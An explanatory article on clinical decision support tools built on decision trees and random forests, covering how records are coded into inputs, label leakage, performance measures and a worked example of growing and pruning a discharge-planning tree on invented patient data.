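# Clinical decision support built on decision trees and random forests

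## What these systems are and how their performance is described

A clinical decision support system is software that advises a clinician about a particular patient, while the clinician still makes the decision. It may warn that two drugs interact, list possible diagnoses, rate the urgency of someone arriving at the emergency department, or propose a treatment. The FDA (2026), which regulates medical devices in the US, gives the example of a program that drafts a treatment plan for a patient with cognitive impairment. The program bases the plan on the patient's diagnosis, other illnesses, age, sex and preferences, and a health professional then reviews, revises and finalizes it.

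*An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020) traces clinical decision support software back to the 1970s, when it was slow to use, poorly connected to other hospital systems and rarely used outside universities. Today it often runs inside the electronic health record, the database where a hospital keeps its patients' histories, test results and orders. Some of these systems base their advice on decision trees. A decision tree sorts patients into groups through a sequence of questions, such as whether the patient has had a stroke or can walk without help, and gives one answer for each final group.

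### Hand-written trees, learned trees and random forests

Experts can write a decision tree by hand from clinical guidelines. Most US emergency departments sort arriving patients with such a set of rules, the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from level 1 (treat immediately) to level 5 (not urgent). According to *Machine learning and artificial intelligence*, a 2021 review of hospital applications, staff still apply the index largely by judgment. The levels vary a good deal between nurses and doctors, and more than half of US patients are assigned level 3, where waits are long. In *Therapy Decision Support Based on Recommender System Methods*, Gräßer, Beckert and colleagues (2017) explain that rules from guidelines in general give a reliable basis for a decision, but writing and updating them is a bottleneck, and they adapt poorly to the individual.

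An algorithm can also learn a single tree from past records by choosing the questions that best separate patients with different outcomes. Brnabic and Hess (2021), in *Systematic literature review of machine learning methods*, cite a tree that Hische and colleagues built to identify people with impaired fasting glucose, a blood sugar level that is raised but below the threshold for diabetes. A clinician can read a short learned tree from top to bottom, like a hand-written one. But the algorithm chooses each question only because it separates the patients in one dataset, so the question may have no medical rationale.

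A random forest averages the predictions of many learned decision trees, each grown on a random sample of patients and choosing among random subsets of inputs. Levin and colleagues at Johns Hopkins built a forest called e-triage for the same task as the Emergency Severity Index. As Levin explained in Health Data Management's *Johns Hopkins develops electronic triage tool to better prioritize ED patients*, the software takes vital signs, the main complaint and the medical history from the electronic record. It then estimates how likely the patient is to die, enter intensive care, need an emergency procedure or be admitted, and converts those estimates into a triage level.

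Averaging several hundred trees usually improves accuracy, but it makes the model harder to read because nobody can follow that many trees at once. In *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, published in May 2026, a forest sorted hospital stays into short and long with an accuracy of 0.88, compared with 0.60 for a single tree. The single tree was also much less stable, with a spread of 0.15 around its average, compared with 0.02 for the forest.

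The US federal office for health information technology (ONC) defines "predictive" decision support in its rules for certifying health record software. The definition covers both learned decision trees and random forests because they derive relationships from training data, but it excludes trees written by hand.

### One patient, from the record to the screen

In a hypothetical case, doctors are considering sending a 78-year-old woman home from hospital after a stroke. The hospital's random forest estimates her chance of an unplanned return within 14 days. If the chance is high, the software suggests a stay on a rehabilitation ward first.

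The data start as written notes. A doctor notes the stroke, and a physiotherapist notes that the patient walks only with a helper. Either note can be wrong, out of date or in another patient's file. A person or a program then turns the notes into clinical codes, which are standard symbols for diagnoses, procedures, symptoms and levels of function. Codes are sometimes left out even when the note is correct. Sutton and colleagues describe a rule-based system that reminded doctors to vaccinate patients who had lost their spleen. The reminder depended on an entry in the problem list, but 71% of the patients whose records contained the word "splenectomy" had no such entry.

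The software then puts the codes and other data into one row of a table. Each column is an input, such as age 78, stroke code present, needs help to walk, or lives alone. If nobody has recorded whether the patient lives alone and the software treats the blank as "no", the row may contain a false entry, and the screen won't show the error.

The random forest receives a row of data about the patient. Its developers trained it on rows from earlier patients, each with a label, which is the outcome or decision the model learns to predict. In this example, the label is whether the patient returned within 14 days. Labels can be wrong, since a patient who returned to a different hospital counts as having stayed well. The earlier patients may also differ from those on the ward today.

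In the simplest kind of forest, which *AI Predictive Model of Mortality and Intensive Care Unit Admission* describes, the probability is the share of trees that predict "yes". If 70 of 500 trees predict that a patient will return, the forest's probability is 70/500, or 14%. The proportion of such patients who actually return may differ.

The hospital needs a threshold to turn the 14% risk estimate into advice. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) argue in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that the threshold should be based on medical consequences, not chosen to maximize a statistic. A threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine false alarms for each true case. If the hospital would not accept that many, the threshold is wrong for it, however well the forest performs. At 10%, the software flags our patient and displays "14% risk of unplanned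 return; consider rehabilitation ward".

Even when a patient's risk of return is high, a stay on the ward may not lower it. The doctor may also follow bad advice or dismiss good advice.

### What the performance figures mean

Suppose the hospital runs the forest on 1,000 patients, and 30 of them return within 14 days. These 30 are the true cases. The invented results are as follows.

| | Returned | Did not return | Total |
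|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 24 | 97 | 121 |
| Not flagged | 6 | 873 | 879 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all patients whom the model classifies correctly, which here is (24 + 873)/1,000, or 89.7%. A program that never flags anyone would have a higher accuracy, 97.0%, because it would be right about the 970 patients who stayed well, but it would find none of the 30 cases. The accuracy of such a program rises as cases become rarer.

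Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the model flags, 24 of 30, or 80%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged, 873 of 970, or 90%. Reporting the two together exposes the program that flags nobody, which has a specificity of 100% and a sensitivity of zero. Both figures, though, start from an outcome that nobody knows when the advice appears. The doctor looking at a flag needs the positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who are true cases. In the table that is 24 of 121, about 20%, so four flags in five are false alarms. (Papers on machine learning often call sensitivity "recall" and positive predictive value "precision".)

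The positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the cases are. Van Calster and colleagues analyse data on ADNEX, a regression model rather than a forest, which estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. Among 894 women, 434 had a malignant tumour. At a threshold of 10%, the model flagged 578 women, of whom 414 had cancer, a positive predictive value of 72%. Its sensitivity was 95% and its specificity 64%. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the positive predictive value would fall to about 8% in a population where only 3% had cancer.

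The measures so far all change with the threshold, but the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) does not depend on any single threshold. It is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen case above a randomly chosen non-case. The invented hospital has 30 × 970 = 29,100 such pairs, and an AUC of 0.90 would mean that the case has the higher score in 26,190 of them, counting each tie as half. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

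The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, not their size. Van Calster and colleagues note that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, but even a woman who almost certainly had cancer would then fall below the threshold for advanced surgery. Calibration, which the AUC does not measure, is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, about 14% of patients given a 14% risk of returning should return. Calibration is usually checked by plotting predicted against observed risk. A cruder check divides the number of observed cases by the number predicted. ADNEX had a high AUC of 0.91, but there were 23% more malignant tumours than it predicted.

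Tree models need their calibration checked as much as any other model. *AI for pRedicting Exacerbations in KIDs with aSthma (AIRE-KIDS)* (2025) used boosted trees, a relative of the random forest in which each new tree corrects the errors of the trees before it. It adjusted the raw outputs afterwards rather than treating them as true probabilities. *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models* (Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 56 models that hospitals and clinics had put into use and found that developers had assessed calibration for only 32% of them.

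Van Calster and colleagues recommend a measure such as net benefit for judging whether the advice is worth having, which none of these figures settles. Net benefit is the number of true cases found minus the number of false alarms, with each false alarm weighted by the harm that the threshold implies. At a threshold of 10%, a false alarm counts for one ninth of a true case. The hypothetical forest therefore has a net benefit of 24 − 97/9, or about 13 per 1,000 patients. Flagging nobody has a net benefit of zero, and flagging everybody has one of 30 − 970/9, or about −78. The forest has the highest net benefit of the three, although it is less accurate than flagging nobody.

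The same team found a similar reversal in the ADNEX data. When they corrected the model's probabilities, calibration and sensitivity improved, but accuracy at the 10% threshold fell. The F1 score, which combines positive predictive value and sensitivity and ignores patients correctly classified as negative, also fell. A developer who chose between the two versions by accuracy or F1 would have kept the one whose probabilities were less well calibrated.

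### From the first trees to 2026

In 1982 Lee Goldman and colleagues published a decision tree, derived by computer from patient data, for diagnosing heart attacks in emergency patients with chest pain. Two years later Leo Breiman, Jerome Friedman, Richard Olshen and Charles Stone described what became a standard method for building such trees in their book *Classification and Regression Trees*, which opens with a tree for identifying heart attack patients at risk of dying within 30 days. Breiman published his paper on random forests in 2001.

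Decision trees and random forests spread widely in research, and more slowly in clinical practice. Brnabic and Hess found 34 studies from 2014 to 2020 that used machine learning to inform the choice of treatment for individual patients. Nineteen used trees or forests, but only two of the 34 tested their model on data from outside the original source. Saelmans and colleagues reviewed 56 models in use. Random forests were the most common type, with 16, followed by logistic regression with 15. The 16 include forests that warn of sepsis in the United States and of delirium in Austria. The search ended in January 2024, so the count covers little of the period in which hospitals began to try language models.

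Researchers still often choose tree models. An August 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-based prediction of tuberculosis treatment failure*, covers 30 studies that named a best model, which was a random forest in nine, a single tree in five and boosted trees in four. It is less clear whether trees are the best choice for tabular records. *AIRE-KIDS* cites earlier work in which they outperformed neural networks on tables, but in *ClinicRealm*, Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that neural networks designed for health records did best on most tasks when training data were ample. They compared 11 conventional models, including a decision tree, a random forest and boosted trees, with 15 large language models. The records followed patients over time, and a neural network can use that sequence, which probably explains much of the disagreement. Forests do comparatively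 well when each patient's data form a single row with no strong pattern in time.

The language models in that comparison had mixed results on coded data. For predicting death in hospital, the best fully trained network reached an AUC of 0.94, while GPT-5, without any training on the task, reached 0.81. When the conventional models had only ten training examples, the best of them scored 0.80, while GPT-4o with a carefully written prompt scored 0.86. A hospital with few past cases therefore has good reason to try a language model first. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

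Mao, Prasadha and colleagues (2026), in *Disease Risk Prediction Using Structured EHR Data*, found a smaller gap between methods when they predicted pancreatic cancer from the records of 3,810 patients. With all codes available, boosted trees had an AUC of 0.903, higher than the language models and specialized clinical models that the team had fine-tuned. A small neural network scored slightly higher, at 0.908, using numerical summaries of each record that a language model had produced. Its lead was larger, 0.65 against 0.52, on a measure that averages positive predictive value over all levels of sensitivity. For a rare cancer, this measure matters more than the AUC.

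The case for tree models in 2026 is partly practical. They can use a table of codes directly, whereas a language model needs the record converted to text first. Fine-tuning the largest language model in Mao and colleagues' study took up to 190 hours. With data from enough past patients, a tree model can come close to the best AUC with far less computation, and a clinician can read the model if it is a single short tree.

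## Turning diagnoses, mobility and preferences into coded inputs

People enter the codes in a tree model's table for other purposes, mainly billing, daily care and official reporting. Those purposes affect which facts have a code, how detailed the code is and when it reaches the record.

### Diagnosis codes

Most countries classify diagnoses with the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). The US has its own, more detailed version, ICD-10-CM. Hospitals there follow the *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* (2026) from CMS, the federal agency that runs the public insurance programs Medicare and Medicaid, and NCHS, the federal office for health statistics. The code set changes every year. The version that took effect on October 1, 2026 has 74,879 codes, after 190 additions and 30 removals, according to Unbound Medicine's *About ICD-10-CM Coding Guide*.

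Professional coders, rather than doctors, usually assign the ICD codes for a hospital stay. Albu, Gao and colleagues (2025) explain in *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* that coders typically do this after the patient has left, so that the hospital can claim payment. A code normally applies to the whole stay and does not show when a doctor made the diagnosis. Which conditions are coded also depends on the type of visit. For an emergency visit, the hospital may code only the complaint that brought the patient in, while the codes for a hospital stay may include long-standing illnesses unrelated to the admission. A woman with diabetes and a broken wrist could therefore have a diabetes code after a hospital stay but not after an emergency visit.

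Clinicians keep a second record of diagnoses, the problem list, while they care for the patient. Its entries often use SNOMED CT, an international vocabulary with several hundred thousand terms for findings, procedures and observations. A problem list can supply a diagnosis during the stay, which billing codes usually cannot. But it can be incomplete because it depends on busy people to update it, as the missing splenectomy entries showed.

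ICD-10-CM has separate families of codes for strokes caused by a blocked artery (I63), strokes caused by bleeding within the brain (I61) and the lasting effects of an earlier stroke (I69), plus a single code for a past stroke with no lasting effects (Z86.73). No single code covers all of these, so a developer who wants a "stroke code present" input has to list the codes that count, preferably with a clinician. If the list includes I69, a patient who still has effects from a stroke ten years ago gets the same "yes" as one who had a stroke last week.

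### Mobility and daily living

Two patients with the same stroke code may differ in whether they can walk, which matters most for their next place of care. Nurses and therapists record such differences on functional scales.

The Barthel Index, published in 1965, rates ten activities: feeding, bathing, grooming, dressing, bowel control, bladder control, using the toilet, moving between bed and chair, walking, and climbing stairs. Points come in steps of five. For using the toilet, for example, a dependent patient scores 0, one who needs some help scores 5, and one who needs none scores 10. The total runs from 0 to 100 (full independence). A patient who cannot walk and a patient who is incontinent can have the same total, so the separate items are usually more useful as inputs.

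US nursing homes that take Medicare or Medicaid patients must complete a standard assessment called the Minimum Data Set. Wojtusiak, Asadzadehzanjani and colleagues (2021) note in *Computational Barthel Index* that nurses usually repeat it every three months and whenever a resident's condition changes, but that most older people outside nursing homes have no comparable record. In *MDS 3.0 Training 2026 Session #3*, Brooks (2026) teaches North Carolina's nursing homes how to fill in Section GG, the part on function. Staff watch the resident for up to three days and enter one code for how the resident usually performs each activity.

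| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 06 | Independent |
| 05 | A helper sets up or cleans up, but does not help during the activity |
| 04 | A helper supervises, gives verbal cues or steadies the resident |
| 03 | A helper does less than half the effort |
| 02 | A helper does more than half the effort |
| 01 | A helper does all the effort, or the activity takes two or more helpers |
| 07 | The resident refused |
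| 09 | Not applicable: the resident did not do this before the illness or injury either |
| 10 | Not attempted because of the surroundings, such as missing equipment |
| 88 | Not attempted because of a medical condition or safety concern |

Some of these answers affect how much Medicare pays the nursing home, so staff have a reason to complete them, but also a reason to favor the answer that raises the payment when a case is unclear.

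Hospitals tend to use shorter scores, such as the Johns Hopkins Highest Level of Mobility scale, which runs from 1 (lying in bed) to 8 (walking 250 feet or more). A developer cannot convert this scale directly into Section GG codes, because it records how far the patient moved and the codes record how much help the patient needed.

### Preferences

Records contain few coded preferences, and most of those are refusals. ICD-10-CM has codes for do-not-resuscitate orders and for procedures that patients declined. Section GG has code 07 for a resident who refused an activity. None of these codes shows where a patient would like to recover. If anyone has asked, the answer is probably in a written note.

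Even designers who set out to support shared decisions may leave preferences out of the inputs. Singh, Schooley and colleagues (2025), in *Human-centered design of a health recommender system for orthopaedic shoulder treatment*, built a prototype that shows surgeons how similar patients with a broken shoulder fared under each treatment. It is not a tree model, but its designers also had to choose which inputs to include. They found 45 relevant patient factors in the literature, searched 953 patient charts by hand for them, and kept 14. These include age, the position of the fracture, dementia and whether the patient lives independently, but no patient preferences. Surgeon and patient consider those when they discuss the results.

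Leaving preferences out of the inputs is reasonable for a tool that only compares outcomes, but it causes problems in a model trained on past decisions, because preferences influenced those decisions. If patients who live with a spouse more often asked to go home, the model may attribute their going home to living with a spouse rather than to their request.

To use preference as an input, a hospital has to add a question with fixed answers, such as "home", "rehabilitation ward", "no preference" and "not asked", and staff have to ask it before the decision. How much the answer should change the advice is a separate medical and ethical choice.

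### From codes to columns

A table with one column for each of almost 75,000 codes would be mostly zeros, and many columns would apply to only a few patients, so developers often group codes. Clinical Classifications Software, a free scheme from a US government agency, sorts ICD codes into a few hundred categories. It covers both ICD-9 and ICD-10, so a model that uses these categories can include records from before and after the US switched to ICD-10 in October 2015.

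Grouping also discards detail. One of the scheme's categories combines strokes from a blocked artery with strokes from bleeding, although the two can differ in treatment and recovery. Albu and colleagues warn that broad categories can weaken the predictive signal, and they recommend extracting both the original codes and the categories so the developer can compare them.

Each category then needs a value. The simplest is 1 if the patient has any code in the category and 0 otherwise. A count of the codes contains more information, since a tree can split on whether the count is at least one and also on whether it is above five. But a high count may reflect frequent appointments rather than severe illness. For example, a patient who sees a physiotherapist every week could collect a dozen stroke codes from a single stroke.

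Both kinds of value depend on how far back the software searches a patient's records. If a hospital extracts its records from 2014 to 2020, a patient admitted in 2014 has almost no visible history, as Albu and colleagues point out. A patient admitted in 2020 with the same illnesses has up to six years of history and looks sicker. The hospital can avoid this by calculating each patient's history from its full records before it extracts the study period, or by applying one fixed period to everyone, such as the two years before admission. A short period misses an amputation that a coder entered once, long ago, while a long one includes illnesses that the patient has recovered from.

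Wojtusiak and colleagues dealt with that problem by recording time itself. An amputation affects walking permanently, while incontinence after an operation may last only a few weeks. They gave each category two inputs: the number of days since its first appearance in the record and the number since its latest. If a category's codes appear at times *tᵢ* and the prediction is made at time *t*, the inputs are

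- days since first diagnosis = the largest value of *t* − *tᵢ*
- days since latest diagnosis = the smallest value of *t* − *tᵢ*

At one assessment, a fictitious patient has values of 500 and 18 for high blood pressure, which are the days since it was first and most recently recorded. Ninety days later the values are 590 and 5, so a doctor must have recorded the condition again in between. The values for blood poisoning go from 210 and 210 to 300 and 300, which means the patient had a single episode.

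A patient who has never had a condition has no number of days since diagnosis to enter, so Wojtusiak and colleagues used −999,999 for the first diagnosis and +999,999 for the latest. They chose the signs deliberately, to control how a tree groups these patients. When it splits on whether the first diagnosis was more than a year ago, patients who never had the condition are grouped with those first diagnosed more recently. When it splits on whether the latest diagnosis was within the past month, they are grouped with those whose latest diagnosis was longer ago.

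Time-based inputs improved the random forest only modestly over 0/1 inputs. For residents without an earlier assessment of function, its AUC rose from 0.78 to 0.79 with the full set of inputs, and from 0.76 to 0.79 with only 50 inputs. The size of the filler number didn't affect the forest, because a tree uses only the order of the values. Logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight, so a value of 999,999 can overwhelm the model. With earlier function scores included, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.94 with 0/1 inputs but only 0.78 with time-based inputs.

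The Section GG levels of function, 01 to 06, are ordered, so a tree can split on whether a patient is at level 04 or above. Codes 07, 09, 10 and 88 record why an activity was not attempted. If a developer leaves them in the same column, a split at "06 or higher" groups people who walk independently with people too ill to try. It is safer to keep the six levels in one column and give each reason its own yes/no column. The level is then blank for a patient who did not attempt the activity, and the developer has to decide how to handle the blank. Unordered categories, such as ward names, also need a yes/no column each.

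The scales also change over time. CMS's *MDS Section G* (2023) records that Section GG replaced the older Section G of the assessment on October 1, 2023. Provider Magazine's *Avoiding Coding Mishaps for Sections G and GG* explains that the older scale ran from 0 for independent to 4 for total dependence. In Section GG, higher scores mean more independence, and an 04 means that the resident needs only supervision or a steadying hand. A model trained on the old numbers would accept the new ones without an error message. The draft specifications in CMS's *Minimum Data Set (MDS) 3.0 Technical Information* add a response value of 12 to the self-care and mobility items, effective October 1, 2027. Software that reads the codes as plain numbers would rank 12 above full independence.

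### How late codes leak the answer

A code can be correct but useless as an input if it was recorded after the clinician needed the advice. For example, a patient may arrive with unexplained abdominal pain, turn out to have appendicitis, develop septic shock and die after a cardiac arrest. The final list of codes includes the cardiac arrest, but only the abdominal pain was known on the first day. A model trained on the final list learns to "predict" death from events that happened just before it. This is label leakage, in which the inputs contain information about the label that would not be available in real use.

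In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed how large the effect can be. They used MIMIC-IV, a public database of patients from a Boston hospital, and trained models to predict death in hospital from the ICD codes of the same stay, excluding vital signs, laboratory results and drugs. The random forest still reached an AUC of 0.971, higher than published models that used the same database and many more kinds of data.

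The forest's two most important inputs were the codes for palliative care and do-not-resuscitate orders. Clinicians and families often make those decisions when they already expect the patient to die, so the few preferences that have codes can be among the worst sources of leakage.

Developers often make the mistake of using ICD codes from a patient's current stay to predict something about that stay. Ramadan and colleagues found this in 37 of 92 studies that made such predictions with MIMIC-IV or its predecessor. According to the database's documentation, coders derive the codes after discharge. It is unknown how often developers make the same mistake with hospitals' private data, but few such data sets are documented as clearly.

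US hospitals also mark whether each diagnosis was "present on admission", but keeping only the codes with this mark is not safe, because coders add it after they have assigned the codes. The mark shows that the patient already had the condition, but not that the diagnosis was available to the software. Ramadan and colleagues consider dated problem-list entries safer, as well as codes from earlier stays that the hospital did not later revise in a dispute with an insurer. They advise developers to fix the moment of prediction first and then use only data already in the record by then.

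The time shown beside an entry can differ from the time it was stored. Albu and colleagues describe a nurse who checks a wound at about 8:20 and enters the observation at 10:13, with 8:20 as its time. In the historical data, the observation appears to be available for a prediction at 9:00, but a live system would not have it until 10:13. Laboratory test delays can exceed a day because a blood sample may take that long to show bacteria. Inputs should therefore use the time when the result became available, while labels should use the time when the nurse took the sample, because that is when the patient had the infection.

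Developers can test for such errors by preparing the inputs twice, once from the complete record of a stay and once from only the data stored up to the time of each prediction. The two versions should be identical. An unexpectedly important input is another warning sign. If a history of blood infection is the best predictor of blood infection, the "history" may include the current stay.

### The Computational Barthel Index Tool

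Wojtusiak and colleagues combined most of these choices in the Computational Barthel Index Tool, which uses coded records to estimate whether a nursing home resident can manage daily activities alone. The tool does not recommend a treatment or a place of care.

The team began with 1.9 million Minimum Data Set assessments that nursing homes of the US Department of Veterans Affairs had completed between 2000 and 2011. After dropping incomplete assessments and residents who had only one, they had 855,731 assessments of 181,213 residents. They converted the answers into nine of the ten Barthel items, leaving out stairs because the homes did not assess that item consistently. They then reduced each item to a yes/no label for whether the resident was fully independent, so a resident who needs a little help with dressing has the same label as one who cannot dress at all.

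The tool has 578 inputs, and 562 of them come from about 199 million dated ICD-9 codes from hospital stays and outpatient visits. The codes were grouped into 281 categories, each with two inputs, the number of days since the first diagnosis and the number since the latest. The other 16 inputs include age, sex and race.

The team trained a separate random forest of about 100 trees for each of the nine activities at each of four times (now and 3, 6 and 12 months ahead). They did this twice, once with the resident's previous function scores also included as inputs and once without, which made 72 forests in total. They tested the forests on residents whose records were not used in training. The table gives the AUC averaged over the nine activities.

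| | Now | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With previous function scores | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Without them | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.73 |

The 0.94 figure depends almost entirely on the previous scores, because the model reached 0.93 when it used them without any diagnoses. Assessments were about 100 days apart on average, and many residents' abilities probably changed little in that time. The tool is therefore very good at updating a recent assessment. For someone who has never had one, such as most patients arriving at a hospital, the relevant figure is 0.79. A single decision tree reached 0.72 on the same task.

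Without previous scores, the forests relied most on age and on the time since the latest diagnosis of delirium, dementia or a similar disorder, followed by the time since the latest urinary infection. This ranking shows how useful each input was for sorting residents, not whether it caused their disability. Urinary infections may simply be more common among people who are already frail.

The results may not apply to other patients, because about 97% of the residents were men and all of them used a health system with unusually long electronic records. The team counted days from the date attached to each diagnosis, but some codes may have entered the record later, so the tool could be less accurate in live use. The team did not test it with clinicians. A home would also need a new way to convert today's Section GG codes into Barthel items before entering them as previous scores.

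The forests were too large for the planned website. Together they took up about 100 gigabytes, and when the server loaded them one at a time, a prediction for a single patient took more than ten minutes. Wojtusiak, Asadzaehzanjani and colleagues (2021) describe in *Online Decision Support Tool That Explains Temporal Prediction* how they rebuilt the tool with boosted trees, which were much smaller and about as accurate. The new version warns users about values outside the range of the training data. But its form is pre-filled with an age of 71 and full independence, so a user who skips those questions submits answers that may be false.

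### An invented set of 100 patients

A small invented data set of 100 past patients from one hospital shows what finished inputs look like. Doctors sent 40 of them to inpatient rehabilitation (R) and 60 home with physiotherapy (H). Each patient's label is the doctors' decision, R or H. It does not record how the patient fared afterwards, as a label such as "returned within 14 days" would.

Each patient has three yes/no inputs, all taken from entries that existed before the decision:

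- **Needs help to walk** is "yes" if the latest walking score was between 01 and 04, since a helper then takes part while the patient walks. It is "no" for 05 and 06.
- **Stroke code present** is "yes" if the problem list contained a code from an agreed list.
- **Prefers home** is the patient's answer to a nurse's question. "No" includes patients with no preference.

| Patients | R | H | Total | Share sent to R |
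|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 40 | 60 | 100 | 40% |
| Needs help to walk | 35 | 15 | 50 | 70% |
| Walks alone | 5 | 45 | 50 | 10% |
| Stroke code | 24 | 16 | 40 | 60% |
| No stroke code | 16 | 44 | 60 | 27% |
| Needs help, prefers home | 9 | 11 | 20 | 45% |
| Needs help, does not prefer home | 26 | 4 | 30 | 87% |
| Walks alone, prefers home | 5 | 25 | 30 | 17% |
| Walks alone, does not prefer home | 0 | 20 | 20 | 0% |

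Walking ability separates the two groups better than the stroke code does. Among patients who need help walking, those who preferred home went to rehabilitation less often, as one would expect. Among those who walk unaided, the pattern is reversed, since all five who went to rehabilitation had preferred home. Perhaps they lived alone or had stairs they could not manage, but no column contains such facts. With so few patients, the reversal could also be due to chance.

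The 20 patients who need help walking and prefer home have identical entries for walking and preference, yet 9 went to rehabilitation and 11 went home. No model can distinguish the two groups using only those two inputs, however many trees it has.

Suppose the developer adds a fourth column for a code that the rehabilitation ward enters when a patient arrives. All 40 patients in group R have the code and none of the 60 in group H do, so a tree could classify all 100 correctly using that column alone. But the column is always empty for new patients, because nobody has decided where to send them yet, so the tree would recommend sending everyone home.

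## Training a decision tree and a random forest

The invented set of 100 patients is small enough to grow a decision tree by hand. The labels are 40 decisions for inpatient rehabilitation (R) and 60 for home (H), and the three inputs are walking, stroke code and preference.

### Choosing the questions

The algorithm compares questions by how mixed the resulting groups are. The usual measure is Gini impurity, which is one minus the sum of the squared shares of each label. For all 100 patients it is

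1 − 0.40² − 0.60² = 0.48

A group in which everyone has the same label has an impurity of 0, and an even mix of two labels has the highest possible value, 0.5. Therneau and Atkinson (2019) interpret impurity as an error rate in *An Introduction to Recursive Partitioning Using the RPART Routines*, the manual for a popular free program. If someone picked a patient at random from a group that is 40% R and 60% H, and guessed R 40% of the time and H 60% of the time, the guess would be wrong in 48% of cases.

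Each question divides the patients into two groups. The algorithm calculates the impurity of each group, averages the two values weighted by group size, and subtracts that average from the impurity before the split, 0.48, to get the gain.

| Question | Impurity if yes | Impurity if no | Weighted average | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs help to walk? | 0.42 (50 patients) | 0.18 (50 patients) | 0.300 | 0.180 |
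| Stroke code present? | 0.48 (40 patients) | 0.39 (60 patients) | 0.427 | 0.053 |
| Prefers home? | 0.40 (50 patients) | 0.50 (50 patients) | 0.451 | 0.029 |

Walking has the largest gain, so it becomes the first question. The algorithm then repeats the search within each of the two new groups. Among the 50 patients who need help, preference lowers the impurity from 0.42 to 0.337, a gain of 0.083. The stroke code has no gain at all in that group, because the share sent to rehabilitation is the same with and without it:

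| Patients sent to R | Stroke code | No stroke code |
|---|---|---|
| Needs help to walk | 21 of 30 (70%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Walks alone | 3 of 10 (30%) | 2 of 40 (5%) |

If the tree stops here, it has three final groups, or leaves. The share of R in each leaf is the tree's predicted probability of R for any new patient who reaches that leaf, and the more common label in the leaf is the tree's recommendation.

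| Leaf | R | H | Probability of R | Recommendation | Misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs help, does not prefer home | 26 | 4 | 0.87 | R | 4 |
| Needs help, prefers home | 9 | 11 | 0.45 | H | 9 |
| Walks alone | 5 | 45 | 0.10 | H | 5 |

The tree misclassifies 18 of the 100 patients, compared with 40 for a program that recommends home for everyone. A patient counts as misclassified if the recommendation differs from the doctors' decision, which may itself have been wrong.

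Preference was the weakest of the three inputs at the start but the best among patients who need help. It is also linked to the decision in opposite directions in the two walking groups. Statisticians call this an interaction. *Methodological Progress Note* (Wray and Byers, 2020) lists the ability to find interactions as one of the main strengths of trees. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the sum to a probability, misses an interaction unless the developer adds a term for it.

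For a numerical input such as age, the algorithm tries every cut point between the values in the data. It chooses the best single question at each step, so it can miss two inputs that are useless separately but informative together. Therneau and Atkinson note that searching several questions ahead would need far more computation.

### Pruning

The algorithm would normally continue. Among the patients who walk alone, a split on the stroke code has the largest gain and lowers the impurity from 0.18 to 0.16. It creates one leaf in which 3 of 10 patients went to rehabilitation and another in which 2 of 40 did. Most patients in each leaf went home, so the software recommends home in both, and the tree still misclassifies 18 patients.

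Therneau and Atkinson explain why measuring impurity is a better way to choose splits than counting errors. Suppose 80% of patients have the same label, and a question separates them into a group where everyone has that label and another where 54% do. The prediction is the same in both groups, so the number of errors does not change, and an algorithm that counted errors would never make this split. But the split isolates the uncertain patients, so the next question can focus on separating them. Near the end of a tree, no further question follows, and such splits only add leaves.

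Developers can stop growth early by setting a minimum number of patients per leaf or a maximum number of levels. Early stopping may cut off a useful question that lies behind a weak one, so the common approach is to grow a large tree and then prune it. Pruning puts a price, α, on each leaf and looks for the smaller tree with the lowest total cost:

cost = share of patients misclassified + α × number of leaves

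| Leaves | Misclassified | Cost if α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (everyone goes home) | 40 of 100 | 0.41 |
| 2 (walking only) | 20 of 100 | 0.22 |
| 3 (walking, then preference) | 18 of 100 | 0.21 |
| 4 (stroke added for those who walk alone) | 18 of 100 | 0.22 |

Any penalty α above zero removes the fourth leaf. The third leaf stays as long as α is below 0.02, because it corrects the predictions for two patients in 100.

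The developer cannot choose α from errors on the training patients, because extra leaves never increase those errors. The usual method is cross-validation, in which the program divides the patients into, say, ten groups, grows and prunes a tree on nine of them, counts the errors in the tenth, and repeats this until each group has been tested once. Errors often level off over a range of tree sizes, so which size has the fewest can depend on chance. Therneau and Atkinson describe a rule that takes the simplest tree whose error is within one standard error of the lowest. In their example of 168 people in cardiac arrest, cross-validation reduced a tree from ten leaves to four, and only three of the 14 inputs remained.

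With 100 patients, the standard error of an 18% error rate is about 4 percentage points. If cross-validation gave the same error rates as the table, the rule would choose the two-leaf tree, which doesn't use the patient's preference. A developer who thinks the preference should count would have to add it back deliberately.

Pruning by errors can also remove information the hospital wants. The fourth leaf changes no recommendation, but it separates patients with a 30% chance of going to rehabilitation from those with a 5% chance. If a physiotherapist assessed everyone above 20%, the hospital would need that leaf to know which of these patients to assess.

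The calculation so far treats both kinds of error as equally bad. If wrongly sending a patient home were twice as harmful as an unnecessary rehabilitation stay, the leaf with a probability of 0.45 should recommend rehabilitation. Tree programs can account for such differences in harm when they choose splits, prune and label the leaves.

### A hospital tree for planning discharge

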